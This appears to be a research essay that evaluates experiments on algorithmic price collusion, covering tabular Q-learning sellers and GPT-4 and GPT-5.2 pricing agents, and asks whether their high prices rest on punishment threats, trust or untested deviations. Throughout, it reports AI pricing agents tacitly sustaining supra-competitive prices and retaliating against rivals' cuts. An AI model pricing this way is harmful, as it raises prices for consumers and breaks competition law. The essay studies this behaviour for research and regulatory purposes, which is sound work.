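The obvious test is to force one agent to deviate and see whether its rival retaliates, though self-interest alone often leads the rival to cut its price too. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a simple version of this test. The experimenters lower one agent's price to the Nash price and count any price cut by the other within five steps as evidence of cooperation backed by punishment.

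The worked Cournot duopoly shows how close the reactions can be. If the rival produces *r* units, a firm gains from expanding until the revenue from one more unit equals its cost of 0.5:

$$\frac{100\,r}{(q+r)^2}=0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad (q+r)^2=200\,r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R(r)=\sqrt{200\,r}-r$$

Against a rival output of 25 units, this gives 45.7, the most profitable deviation for a single period. If the rival instead deviates from 25 to 45.7, the firm's best response is √9,140 − 45.7, or 49.9, almost exactly the Nash output of 50. The size of the deviation hardly matters, because the best response stays between 48.6 and 50 for any rival output from 35 to 65.

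A punisher that follows Friedman's trigger strategy therefore moves to an output of 50. A short-sighted firm that starts looking for a better output only when its profit falls from 32.5 to 17.9 moves to 49.9. A trusting firm also moves to 49.9 if it stops trusting its rival and pursues its own profit, but to 45.7 if it reciprocates. Their profits differ by about 0.1, and nobody could reliably tell them apart by output in a noisy run.

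The rival's next moves are more informative. If the deviator returns to 25 units and stays there, the trigger strategist remains at 50, the short-sighted firm moves to 45.7 and the reciprocator goes back to 25. A carrot-and-stick punisher also goes back to 25 once it has punished, so a return to 25 does not distinguish it from the reciprocator.

Price competition has the same problem, since the best response to a price cut is usually another cut. Suppose two sellers share the monopoly price of 1.925 and an experimenter forces one to cut to 1.66. The other's best response is about 1.55, so if it starts to maximize its short-term profit, it will cut by 1.4 times as much as its rival did. Tran and Yu's lower figure, 0.29 to 0.44 times, applies to a seller that was best-responding all along. A seller that has been pricing above its best response can cut by more than its rival did without meaning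 to punish anyone.

### Saved and replayed runs

The sharper tests compare what an agent does after a change with what the same agent would have done without it. This comparison is hard to make with people, who can't forget a betrayal. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, needed a special method to observe how the same person behaves with and without future interaction. With software, an experimenter can save a run, change one thing and rerun it.

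A frozen Q-learning pair is easy to replay because the two policies and the last two prices determine everything that follows. Any difference between a replay with a change and one without must come from the change. To replay a language model, the experimenter gives it the same market record and notes again, as Fish and colleagues do when they reset a finished run to an earlier period. The model's answers vary randomly, so the experimenter needs many replays with the change and many without. Regulators who have only market data can't run these replays. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such data record only how one group of algorithms behaved together.

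### Taking away the rival's power to retaliate

A threat can't restrain an agent that knows its rival will never react. The most direct test is therefore to fix the rival at a restrained choice and tell the agent that the rival will stay there whatever happens. Deshpande and Jacobson could have run this test by setting their fixed opponent to 75 units instead of 150 and saying so in the prompt. In the worked duopoly, the rival would stay at 25, and the agent would earn 36.8 instead of 32.5 in every period by deviating.

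An agent that held back out of fear should raise its output to 45.7 at once. One with enough guilt should stay at 25. An agent that had never tried a larger output may also stay, because it knows the rival won't react but not that producing more would raise its profit. A second step distinguishes the last two. The experimenter makes the agent produce 45.7 for a few periods, lets it see the higher profit, and then leaves it free to choose. Only the guilty agent should then return to 25.

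Trust based on similarity is an exception. An agent with this kind of trust holds back because it expects its copy to choose as it does. A rival with a fixed output no longer faces the same decision, so the agent loses that reason and should deviate, just as an agent that fears punishment does.

The agent may also disbelieve the announcement, take it as a hint to exploit the rival, or feel that it owes nothing to a rival that had no choice. Letting the rival move first removes the need for a promise in the current period, but fear of later retaliation remains. Ghidoni and Suetens note in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that moving in turn doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation can be an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Letting the rival move first therefore works best in a period that both players know is the last.

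This test doesn't work on Q-learners because experimenters can't tell them anything. If learning stays on, a Q-learner that keeps exploring will eventually exploit a fixed rival, whatever restrained it before. If learning is off, it can only follow its Q-table. Experimenters can still examine the table by pairing the agent with scripted rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use three such rivals, which always charge the monopoly price, always charge the Nash price, and play grim trigger, respectively. An agent with a working model of threats should cooperate with grim trigger and compete with the rival that always charges the Nash price. Play has to start at the cooperative price. From a random start, the first price would count as a deviation, and grim trigger would then charge the Nash price in every round, just as the constant Nash rival does.

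The threat of punishment also disappears when agents know which period is last. A fearful agent should deviate in that period, or earlier if it reasons backwards from the end. A reciprocator should still respond to restraint with restraint, and an agent that doesn't know deviation is profitable should carry on as before. *Conditional Cooperation* applies this logic to people who play a repeated version of the sequential prisoner's dilemma.

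However, a trusting agent may expect its rival to deviate at the end, and so deviate too. The rival should therefore move first, so that the agent can see it hasn't deviated. Habit is harder to rule out. Reuben and Suetens, in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, designed games in which returning cooperation only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone who maximises their payoff, whatever they believe. A player who does this anyway can't be calculating correctly. Language models have probably been trained on many accounts of players who defect in the last round, and might imitate them. The test has no direct equivalent for Q-learners, since their tables don't count periods. Training one with a discount factor of 0 would produce a different agent rather than test the existing one.

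The third way is to hide the agents' actions from each other. A language-model agent must also be told that its rival can't observe its price, because an agent that can't see the rival's price may still fear that the rival can see its own. Fear of punishment should then stop restraining the agent, unless it expects a collective threat of the kind Green and Porter described, which responds to poor market results. Trust should keep restraining the agent for as long as it expects restraint from its rival, and an agent that has never tested a deviation has no reason to change.

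Hiding a rival's prices from a language model is difficult because the model's own sales reveal them. In the standard market, a seller that charges 1.925 sells 0.365 units if its rival charges the same and 0.216 if the rival cuts to 1.66. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) make this point about their own language-model runs in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Random swings in demand would make the rival's price harder to infer. Bichler and colleagues have also run language-model agents with rival prices hidden, so the design is at least workable.

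With Q-learners, the programmer can leave the rival's price out of the table. A frozen policy then cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so any high price that remains must have a cause other than the threat of punishment. But this also makes the table smaller, and an agent with a smaller table may learn differently for reasons unrelated to punishment. In Arslan and colleagues' design, the agent distinguishes 16 combinations of recent prices when it sees its rival's price and 4 when it doesn't.

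### Measuring the reaction

If the rival can react, the experimenter has to show that its reaction goes beyond self-interest. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes costly punishment, which lowers the punisher's own short-term profit, from non-costly punishment, which may be only the ordinary competitive response. In the duopoly, a firm that produces 80 units after its rival moves to 45.7 earns 3.6 less than it would with its best response. Neither a short-sighted firm nor a merely disappointed one would give up that profit to hurt its rival.

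Costly punishment is therefore good evidence of a threat, though envy could also produce it. Its absence is only weak evidence against one, because an agent can also deter defection by returning to the Nash output, which costs it almost nothing in this market.

Arslan and colleagues measure how frozen pricing agents react to being undercut. They let a pair settle for 40 rounds, then split the run into two branches. In one branch, they force one seller's price four grid steps below its rival's. They add up how much lower the rival prices over the next 25 rounds than in the undisturbed branch, then subtract the reaction of a hypothetical seller that best-responds to the same sequence of prices. They prove that a rival that only best-responds, even with a delay, scores close to zero.

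A positive score still doesn't establish a punishment strategy, as they acknowledge. In the earlier example, the seller drops from 1.925 to 1.55 after its rival's cut, while the imaginary best-responder moves only from 1.66 to 1.55. Most of the seller's drop therefore counts as enforcement, although the seller has only stopped pricing above its best response. An experimenter should also check whether the price fell below the best response. An average over many pairs can be misleading too, since a mild average reaction might combine harsh punishers with agents that didn't react at all. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* therefore examines how the reactions vary from run to run.

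*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) examines forced price rises as well as cuts. A reciprocator should follow its rival upwards, and a seller that only wants to deter undercutting has no reason to respond with a price war. A price war after a rise therefore casts doubt on the punishment explanation, but it can't refute it, because a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed course. If the agent has rarely faced such a rise, its reaction may also depend on whatever its table happens to contain.

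The recovery after a deviation also needs a control, because prices can return to their old level without any forgiveness. Two frozen policies on a table of 225 situations always lead from a given situation to the same next one, so play must eventually repeat itself and may return to the old price from any starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso run the same test on tables filled with random numbers to see how often prices return by chance. They also write punishing policies by hand in the same format to check that the table can represent them.

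Even a genuine punishment may not deter deviation. Calvano and colleagues force a price cut for one period, after which the agent returns to its learned policy, but an agent that planned for the punishment might do better. Suppose a rival producing 25 units responds to any increase in a firm's output by producing 35 units for one period, then returns to 25 whatever the firm does. A firm that expands once and goes straight back to 25 gains 4.3 and then loses 8.3, so the punishment seems to work. But if the firm produces 48.7 units during the punishment, it loses only 3.7. At a discount factor of 0.95, its net gain is about 0.8, and it can repeat the deviation.

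With a frozen Q-learner as the rival, an experimenter can calculate the best possible deviation exactly. Let σ(*s*) be the price that the rival's table prescribes in situation *s*. The most that an agent can earn from there is

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\left[\pi(p,\sigma(s))+\delta\,V(p,\sigma(s))\right]$$

where the pair (*p*, σ(*s*)) is the next situation. A computer can solve this for all 225 situations at once. If the best plan earns no more than the agent already does, the rival's reactions are enough to deter it. A gain means that something else must explain the agent's restraint, such as an unconditional disposition, a mistaken fear or a deviation it never tested. Language models have no table to solve, but an experimenter can try many deviations on replayed runs. The best one found shows that the agent could have gained at least that much.

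### Changing the partner or the notes

Rematching agents with new partners tests whether their restraint persists. A punishment rule should still sustain restraint if the new partner follows the same rule. Trust based on similarity should persist between copies of one model and weaken between different models. Restraint that depends on the agent not having tested deviations may break down, because a new partner leads the agent into situations where its estimates are poor.

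Lopes de Moraes and De Losso pair Q-learners from separate training runs with learning switched off, so the agents can't adapt. Arslan and colleagues also change the pairings during training. Their four agents either keep one partner throughout or switch partners at random after each episode, so that each agent learns from playing three rivals instead of one.

A breakdown of collusion after rematching doesn't rule out punishment threats. Two agents that punish deviations but learned different prices might each treat the other as a deviator from the first period, and any policy may perform badly with an unfamiliar partner. With language models, the experimenter also has to decide whether agents keep their market record and notes. An agent that keeps them expects its old partner's behaviour, but removing them makes the test a new run.

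Editing the notes is a test for language models only. Fish and colleagues replace an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars or about undercutting, and then record its next price. Notes about the rival and about profits could separate all three explanations:

- **No retaliation:** a note that the rival never reacts to price cuts should lead a fearful agent to cut its price, but not a trusting one.
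- **Goodwill:** a note that the rival is holding back on purpose and will go on doing so should help a trusting agent keep its price up. A fearful agent should take it as permission to cut.
- **Profit:** a note that a cut to 1.66 raises this period's profit by a fifth should matter mainly to an agent that didn't know.

"Avoid a price war" is closer to an instruction than a belief, and an agent may just obey it, so factual notes are better. Fish and colleagues also erase the agent's other notes (its insights) in case they contradict the new sentence. The erasure alone might change the price. A control that adds a neutral sentence and erases the same notes would measure that effect.

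The table sets out the predictions, taking trust to mean reciprocity. The fifth column marks the explanations that each test leaves together.

| Test | Punishment threat | Implicit trust | Untested deviation | Not separated | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation, any reaction counts | Reacts | Reacts | Often reacts | All three | Both |
| Rival publicly fixed at restraint | Deviates | Holds back | Holds back until it sees that deviating pays | Trust and untested deviation, at first | Language models |
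| Known last period | Deviates | Holds back if the rival does | No change | Trust and untested deviation | Language models |
| Actions hidden from both sides | Deviates | Holds back while it expects restraint | No change | Trust and untested deviation | Both |
| Reaction harsher than the best response | Possible | No, unless envious | Not expected | Trust and untested deviation | Both |
| Forced price rise | No price war, unless any departure triggers one | Follows upwards | No consistent pattern | Threat and untested deviation | Both |
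| Best deviation against a frozen rival | No gain | No gain if the rival answers in kind | Gain | Threat and trust | Q-learners; roughly, language models |
| Rematching | Survives if the rules match | Survives between similar agents | May break down | Threat and untested deviation, after a breakdown | Both |
| Edited notes | Cuts if told of no retaliation | Keeps price up if told of goodwill | Cuts if told of the profit | None, if the agent treats notes as facts | Language models |

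### Pairs that behaviour doesn't separate cleanly

A forgiving punisher and a reciprocator behave differently only when retaliation is impossible. A test can therefore distinguish them only if the agent understands and believes that retaliation is impossible, and nobody can make a Q-learner understand or believe this.

Mistaken fear and untested deviation are even harder to tell apart, because fear keeps the agent from testing a deviation. A low estimate for a price cut in a Q-learner's table could come from past punishment or from the agent hardly ever trying the cut. A log of how often each cell changed during training would help distinguish the two, but it is evidence of how the agent learned rather than how it behaves. If a language model writes that undercutting risks a price war, it could also belong to either group.

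Trust is hard to distinguish from a built-in tendency to set high prices. Either can keep an agent's prices high when its rival's behaviour is fixed, in the last period, and when actions are hidden. An agent with a rigid tendency should also set high prices against a competitive rival, whereas a reciprocator would compete. But if the agent abandons high prices once the rival charges a low one, its behaviour will look like reciprocity.

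Asking an agent why it chose a price doesn't settle which explanation is correct. Fish and colleagues cite research finding that language models are unreliable at reporting how they would act in different situations, and that their stated reasons can be misleading. They therefore test whether changing the written reasoning changes the price. Even if it does, the written reasoning may only partly determine the agent's choice.

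## Whether Q-learning agents really punish price cuts

Q-learning agents don't explain their prices, but experimenters can inspect their frozen policies. The claim that these agents punish price cuts comes mainly from Calvano and colleagues, and much of the later dispute concerns one of their experiments.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of sellers in the standard market until their behaviour settled. They then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price to its myopic best response for one period, after which both sellers returned to their learned rules.

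The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then rose back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival's next price was about 1.54 on average. The forced cut lowered the deviator's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

This looks like punishment, and Calvano and colleagues had further reasons to think so. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further in the next period. If prices had simply been drifting back to their resting point, they would have started rising at once. The deviator also kept its price low when it could set its own price again, as if it expected retaliation, although its rival's last price was still high. Across different learning and exploration rates, harsher responses were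 also associated with higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

A short-sighted seller would also answer a cut with a cut, so the size of the response matters. From a shared price of 1.78, the rival went to about 1.54 however deep the forced cut was. The logit formula gives a best response of about 1.59 after a small cut to 1.74, and about 1.45 after a deep cut to 1.43. The agents therefore priced below the best response after small cuts and above it after large ones. In the main experiment, where the forced price was about 1.61, their response almost matched the best response of 1.53. A fixed response doesn't look like ordinary competition, but it is compatible with punishment, since Abreu's penal codes don't depend on the size of the deviation either.

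Calvano and colleagues also rematched sellers from different sessions, turning exploration off but leaving learning on. The profit index fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The researchers concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific", so even by their account the sellers had not learned a general way of dealing with rivals.

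### Doubts about the price pattern

Epivent and Lambin forced sellers to raise their prices and found that price wars followed increases as well as cuts. Some pairs settled on outcomes less profitable than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from them. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. But punishing departures from an outcome less profitable than competition doesn't protect a profitable arrangement, so the same reaction at a high price may not serve that purpose either.

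The pattern can also appear when the sellers' rules don't form an equilibrium, as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed with an example. They reduced the market to two prices, monopoly (high) and Nash (low). Seller A charges the high price except after a period in which it alone charged the low one. Seller B charges the high price except after a period in which A alone charged the low one. Now suppose an experimenter forces A to cut:

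| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | 0.338 |
| 1 | Low (forced) | High | 0.368 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 0.223 |
| 3 | High | High | 0.338 |

A gains 0.030 in period 1 and loses 0.115 in period 2, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. But B could undercut A forever, because A keeps its price high when B cuts. B would then earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338.

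The example is a little less damaging than it sounds, because B does punish A, and forcing the cut on B instead would have shown that A never punishes B. If such lopsided pairs had been common in Calvano and colleagues' sessions, far more than 5 per cent of the forced cuts should have been profitable. But the example does show that testing one deviation by one seller isn't enough to establish that the pair is in equilibrium.

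With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of rules, and they found three equilibria. In one, both sellers always charge the Nash price, and in another both play grim trigger. In the third, both play win-stay-lose-shift, charging the high price if they charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41 per cent reached win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 per cent grim trigger and 3.6 per cent permanent Nash pricing. The remaining 53 per cent or so reached no equilibrium, yet across all the pairs both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. A good share of the high prices were therefore charged without an equilibrium threat to punish price cuts.

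Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn raised a different doubt in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). Machine-learning systems often overfit, which means they learn quirks of their training data that don't hold elsewhere. A pricing agent's training data come from its partner, so testing it against that same partner can't reveal overfitting. When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs and switched learning off, collusion consistently broke down. At some settings, it could survive if each agent saw only its own last price, which left it with simpler patterns to learn. Those agents couldn't have been punishing price cuts, because they didn't see their rivals' prices.

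### Testing 1,024 frozen pairs

In their 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied these tests, and some new ones, to one set of frozen policies. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents for two million periods each and first reproduced the original result. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. They then tested whether a punishment scheme explained this response.

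When one seller was forced up to the monopoly price of 1.925, its rival cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. The rival's price fell in 960 pairs. A short-sighted seller would have cut only to about 1.66, so short-term self-interest doesn't explain the size of the drop. Since agents respond this way to a price rise, their response to a forced cut can't show that they distinguish cheating from a cooperative move. They could be following a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price.

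In 914 pairs (89 per cent), all 225 situations led to the same final pattern. Prices in those pairs would return after any disturbance, so the return to high prices can't be evidence of forgiveness. The table's format doesn't fully explain the return either. Trained tables returned to the old price in 99 per cent of trials and took 5 periods on average, while tables filled with random numbers did so in 70 per cent and took 14.

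This removes a piece of evidence for punishment but isn't evidence against it, because two win-stay-lose-shift sellers, who punish price cuts, also return to the high price from every situation.

Each agent then faced a scripted grim-trigger rival, which would switch permanently to the Nash price if undercut. Play started at the cooperative price, and 77 per cent of the agents undercut the rival within four periods. Against nine scripted rivals, the agents' average collusion index was 0.155, compared with 0.67 against their own partners. These results rule out the idea that the agents understood threats in general. An agent may still have been sensitive to its own partner's responses, the only ones it had the chance to learn. It had probably never met a grim-trigger seller, since Calvano and colleagues never saw one emerge from training. Under that strategy, one accidental price cut while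 both sellers were experimenting would have trapped them at low prices for a long time.

If the price wars were ordinary competition, an agent's price should follow the best response to its rival's last price. The average correlation between the two was only 0.18, and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as evidence that the policies lack the structure that a threat requires. It seems to me better evidence against short-sighted competition than against punishment, because an agent that is punishing its rival doesn't need to follow its best response.

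Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested two hand-written punishment rules in the same table format. One charged the Nash price for as long as its rival undercut, then stopped punishing. The other used its own last price to track whether punishment had begun, and never stopped. Both worked, so the small table isn't what prevented the agents from learning a clear punishment rule.

### What happens with a new partner

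When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched agents from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This result is closer to the original study's than it first appears. An index of 0.134 means a price of about 1.53. Two sellers charging that price would have a profit index of about 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Calvano and colleagues saw before their agents relearned.

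Differences in the prices agents had learned don't fully explain the collapse. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index still fell to 0.138. These agents had the same price but lacked a shared way of returning to it from other situations.

Still, the rematched agents weren't pricing at random, since random choices from the 15 prices would average 1.70, well above 1.53. Their tables evidently contain low prices for most unfamiliar situations, perhaps because of early training. For a long time each agent faces a rival that chooses mostly at random, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58. An agent could learn to charge roughly that in almost every situation, then learn a high price only for the few that it and its partner keep visiting. Any disturbance, up or down, large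 or small, would then lead the pair to charge low prices. This would look like punishment, although neither agent had learned it as a response to cheating.

Nobody has tested this account directly, but another result fits it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained agents on finer price grids for the same two million periods. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, and with 100 prices the pairs hardly differed. They conclude that coordination weakens when agents spread the same exploration over more situations. But an index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a random rival, so these agents may not have got past the first stage of learning. Calvano and colleagues trained their agents until behaviour settled and still found a profit index of 70 per cent with 100 prices.

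### A single cut and a longer plan

The most important disagreement is about whether deviating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original test and found that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards.

They then calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner, taking the partner's responses into account. On average, this plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair contained two such agents. A seller in a typical pair earns about 0.32 per period, so a 17.5 per cent gain would raise its profit to around 0.38. That is more than the 0.337 it would earn if both charged the monopoly price, so the seller must be profiting at its partner's expense.

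A longer plan can gain where a single cut loses, partly because the seller doesn't have to return to its learned rule. That rule would have it join the price war and then raise its price again along with its rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) describes an extreme case in which algorithms learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. High prices are stable there because each seller punishes itself after cutting. A forced cut would look costly in such a market, but a seller that ignored its own rule could undercut its rival without retaliation.

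Calvano and colleagues' equilibrium check seems to contradict the 17.5 per cent figure. In about half their sessions, both sellers were playing a best response to each other in the situations they reached, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 per cent of profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the two studies measured different things. They understand Calvano and colleagues to have changed one price at a time and assumed that the agent then went back to its learned rule.

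On that reading, the numbers can be reconciled. Suppose that improving one period's price adds a fraction *g* to total discounted profit. An agent that makes such an improvement in every period gains

$$g\left(1+0.95+0.95^2+\cdots\right)=\frac{g}{1-0.95}=20\,g$$

A gain of 17.5 per cent therefore needs improvements of only about 0.9 per cent each. The sellers had little to gain from changing a price in their usual situations, but across all 225 situations Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 per cent. A seller that left the usual path and stayed off it could accumulate many such gains.

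However, Calvano and colleagues say they compared each strategy with the best response to the rival's full strategy. If they did allow for the best continuation, the studies do conflict, since one found equilibrium in half its pairs and the other in one pair out of 1,024. Running both calculations on the same tables would show whether they do.

The training methods also differed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed two million periods and restarted play from a random situation every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gain is much larger than 0.2 per cent.

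These results are also relevant to whether the agents' low estimates for price cuts are accurate. The agents had some experience of cutting prices, since random exploration alone had updated each cell about 20 times in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. But most of those trials came early, while the rival was still choosing prices largely at random. A cell's value also depends on the estimates for the situations that follow, so it can be wrong even if the agent has tried that price often. The agents have not tested deviating through a sequence of prices against a rival whose behavior has settled, and a table built this way can easily undervalue that deviation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore describe the outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, and suggest that the agents may reach it through spontaneous coupling.

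### What survives of the punishment explanation

Calvano and colleagues defended their reading in a 2023 follow-up, which classed their agents' collusion as genuine. They cited the forced-cut results and the fall in prices as the agents became less patient. They contrasted this with the spurious high prices of agents whose tables start with very high estimates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answer that the original agents' collusion is partly genuine and partly spurious. In their view, the response to a single cut is a real deterrent, but an agent that overlooks a much better plan is failing to optimise.

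The best support for the punishment explanation comes from simpler markets. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the most common outcome was win-stay-lose-shift, a true equilibrium that includes a punishment. Almost no pairs played it until exploration had fallen to about 29 per cent, the point at which it first becomes an equilibrium. This suggests that profit played a part in the agents learning the rule, since otherwise there would be no reason for it to appear only then. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that Q-learners in a stylised market learned to punish deviations, and that the most successful of them played win-stay-lose-shift.

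Other learning methods give mixed results. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. In the rest, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a per cent. Those agents could easily miss such a small gain, so they might hold their prices without much threat of punishment.

The best possible plan may also be too strict a standard. To find it, a seller would need to know its rival's entire table, and the rival would have to stop learning while the seller exploited it. In a real market, the seller would have to experiment at a cost against a rival that was learning too. In practice, a threat that deters every simple deviation might be enough to keep prices high. But the punishment explanation says that agents don't deviate because it would be unprofitable, and this defence gives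 up part of that explanation by accepting that deviating would often be profitable here.

All of the audit's results come from tabular agents in one market, with one price grid for the main tests and a discount factor of 0.95. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make no claim about agents that use neural networks, which might learn clearer punishment rules. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that earlier findings of collusion depended heavily on stable policies and unrealistically symmetric sellers, which is another reason for caution about applying those findings to real markets.

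On this evidence, I think the agents do respond to price cuts in a way that hurts the deviator and makes a single cut a bad idea. But the response isn't specific to cheating, and it is too easy to exploit to fully explain why prices stay high.

### Does anything here resemble trust?

Apart from its random experiments, a Q-learner always picks the price with the highest estimated profit for itself, and its partner's profit plays no part in those estimates. So when an agent passes up a 17.5 per cent gain at its partner's expense, the reason is that its estimates are wrong, not that it is loyal, even if it cooperates with that partner but not with strangers.

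The agents' behaviour doesn't look like reciprocity either. A reciprocating seller would welcome a rival's price rise, but these agents usually responded with a price war. Against a scripted rival that always charged the monopoly price, their average collusion index was only 0.22. Trust based on similarity also seems a poor explanation, since agents trained in the same way, in the same market, set prices close to the Nash price when they first met.

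Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the high price a convention that the pair keeps, which seems a better description than trust. Two people who always meet at the same café can rely on each other to turn up without either being trustworthy, and the habit doesn't help them meet anyone else. The comparison is imperfect because most of these agents could gain by abandoning the high price, while neither person could gain by going to a different café alone.

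## Whether fear of a price war keeps language models' prices high

Language-model agents write notes about their plans, and in a few of these notes they warn themselves against starting a price war. Fish and colleagues treat the warnings as a clue to why prices stay high. They think the agents avoid price cuts partly because they fear retaliation, and that the agents also retaliate when a rival cuts its price. This is the punishment explanation applied to language models, and Fish and colleagues tested it by editing the agents' notes and measuring how the agents react to each other's prices.

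### High prices under two prompts

To find a model that could set sensible prices, Fish and colleagues first tested five models in a market with no competitor. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and from period 101 on it earned 99 per cent of the maximum profit in 96 per cent of periods. Its high prices against a rival therefore probably don't come from a general inability to find a profitable price. But the test included no rival, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would notice when undercutting one was profitable.

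They then ran 21 duopolies of 300 periods with each of their two prompts. The profit prompt stressed long-run profit, and the undercutting prompt mentioned that undercutting increases sales. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.689 on average, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. They earned 0.286 per period, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. Agents with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

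Fish and colleagues separately asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor would typically sell more units, and agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. So the agents with the profit prompt knew that undercutting usually increases sales, but they may not have known that it raises profit, and may therefore have left it untested.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the newer model also prices well above Nash. Its average profit was only 0.272, whereas two sellers that both charged a steady 1.79 would earn about 0.325 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, sellers or periods. They report only prices and profits for GPT-5.2, and their evidence about fear comes from GPT-4.

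### Planting a fear of price wars

The agents in the 42 GPT-4 runs wrote 88,419 sentences of plans. Fish and colleagues found "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 of them, about 60 per cent of which came from agents with the profit prompt. To check whether these sentences were about avoiding price wars or starting them, they used a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared it with reference sentences of both kinds. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding a price war.

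This is a correlation, since the profit prompt could have raised prices and produced the warnings separately. To test for a causal effect, the researchers chose three warnings that agents with the profit prompt had written, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". For each agent in each of the 42 saved runs, they reset the market to just before one of periods 2 to 13, replaced the agent's plans with one of the warnings, erased its insights and recorded the next price. Three warnings, 84 agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 prices to compare with the originals.

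The planted warnings raised the price by 0.039 on average, about a twelfth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues also planted four sentences about undercutting, which lowered the price by 0.038.

| Planted text | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about price wars | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Plan to undercut | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, because a warning changed their prices less. The two rows together make this a bit more convincing. Under either prompt, agents priced 0.07 to 0.08 higher with the planted warning than with the planted undercutting plan. Without planted text, agents with the profit prompt priced about 70 per cent of the way from the undercutting price to the warning price, and agents with the undercutting prompt about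 30 per cent. The profit prompt therefore produced behaviour closer to that of an agent that had just read a warning. But an agent that kept its price high for some other reason would behave the same way.

The experiment shows that the notes influence prices. It's less clear that a belief about retaliation is responsible, since the agents may have just obeyed the instruction in each warning. An instruction to "avoid drastic price drops" without a reason might have had the same effect.

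Erasing the insights is a smaller concern. Both kinds of planting involved the same erasure, so it can't explain the difference between them, although it could have raised or lowered both results. In the market with no competitor, GPT-4 still found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when Fish and colleagues erased its insights every period, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased its plans as well.

The timing matters more, because the agents had barely begun to learn about the market by period 13. Fish and colleagues also recorded only the single price that followed each change. They showed that a warning can push prices up while agents are still searching for a price. They didn't add or remove warnings in a market that had been stable for 200 periods, and doing so would give better evidence of what keeps a high price in place.

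The warnings were also rare in ordinary play. The agents wrote 25,200 sets of plans, and at most about one in 105 mentioned a price war. If each mention raised the next price by 0.039, the direct effect on the average price would be less than a thousandth of a unit. Yet even the agents with the undercutting prompt charged 0.216 above Nash. Fear can explain a premium of that size only if the agents usually act on it without writing it down. Fish and colleagues think that agents with the profit prompt act on unwritten fear, but if so, we can't tell from the notes how often they do.

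One robustness check also weakens the link between warnings and prices. When the researchers changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, the agents' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price stayed almost the same, at 1.685. An agent that cares less about the future should also be less deterred by retaliation, which may have offset the effect of the added concern.

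### How strongly the agents react to each other

For their second test, Fish and colleagues looked at the prices themselves. An agent that punishes price cuts should charge less after its rival has charged less. They estimated the equation

$$p_{\text{own},t}=c+a\,p_{\text{own},t-1}+b\,p_{\text{rival},t-1}$$

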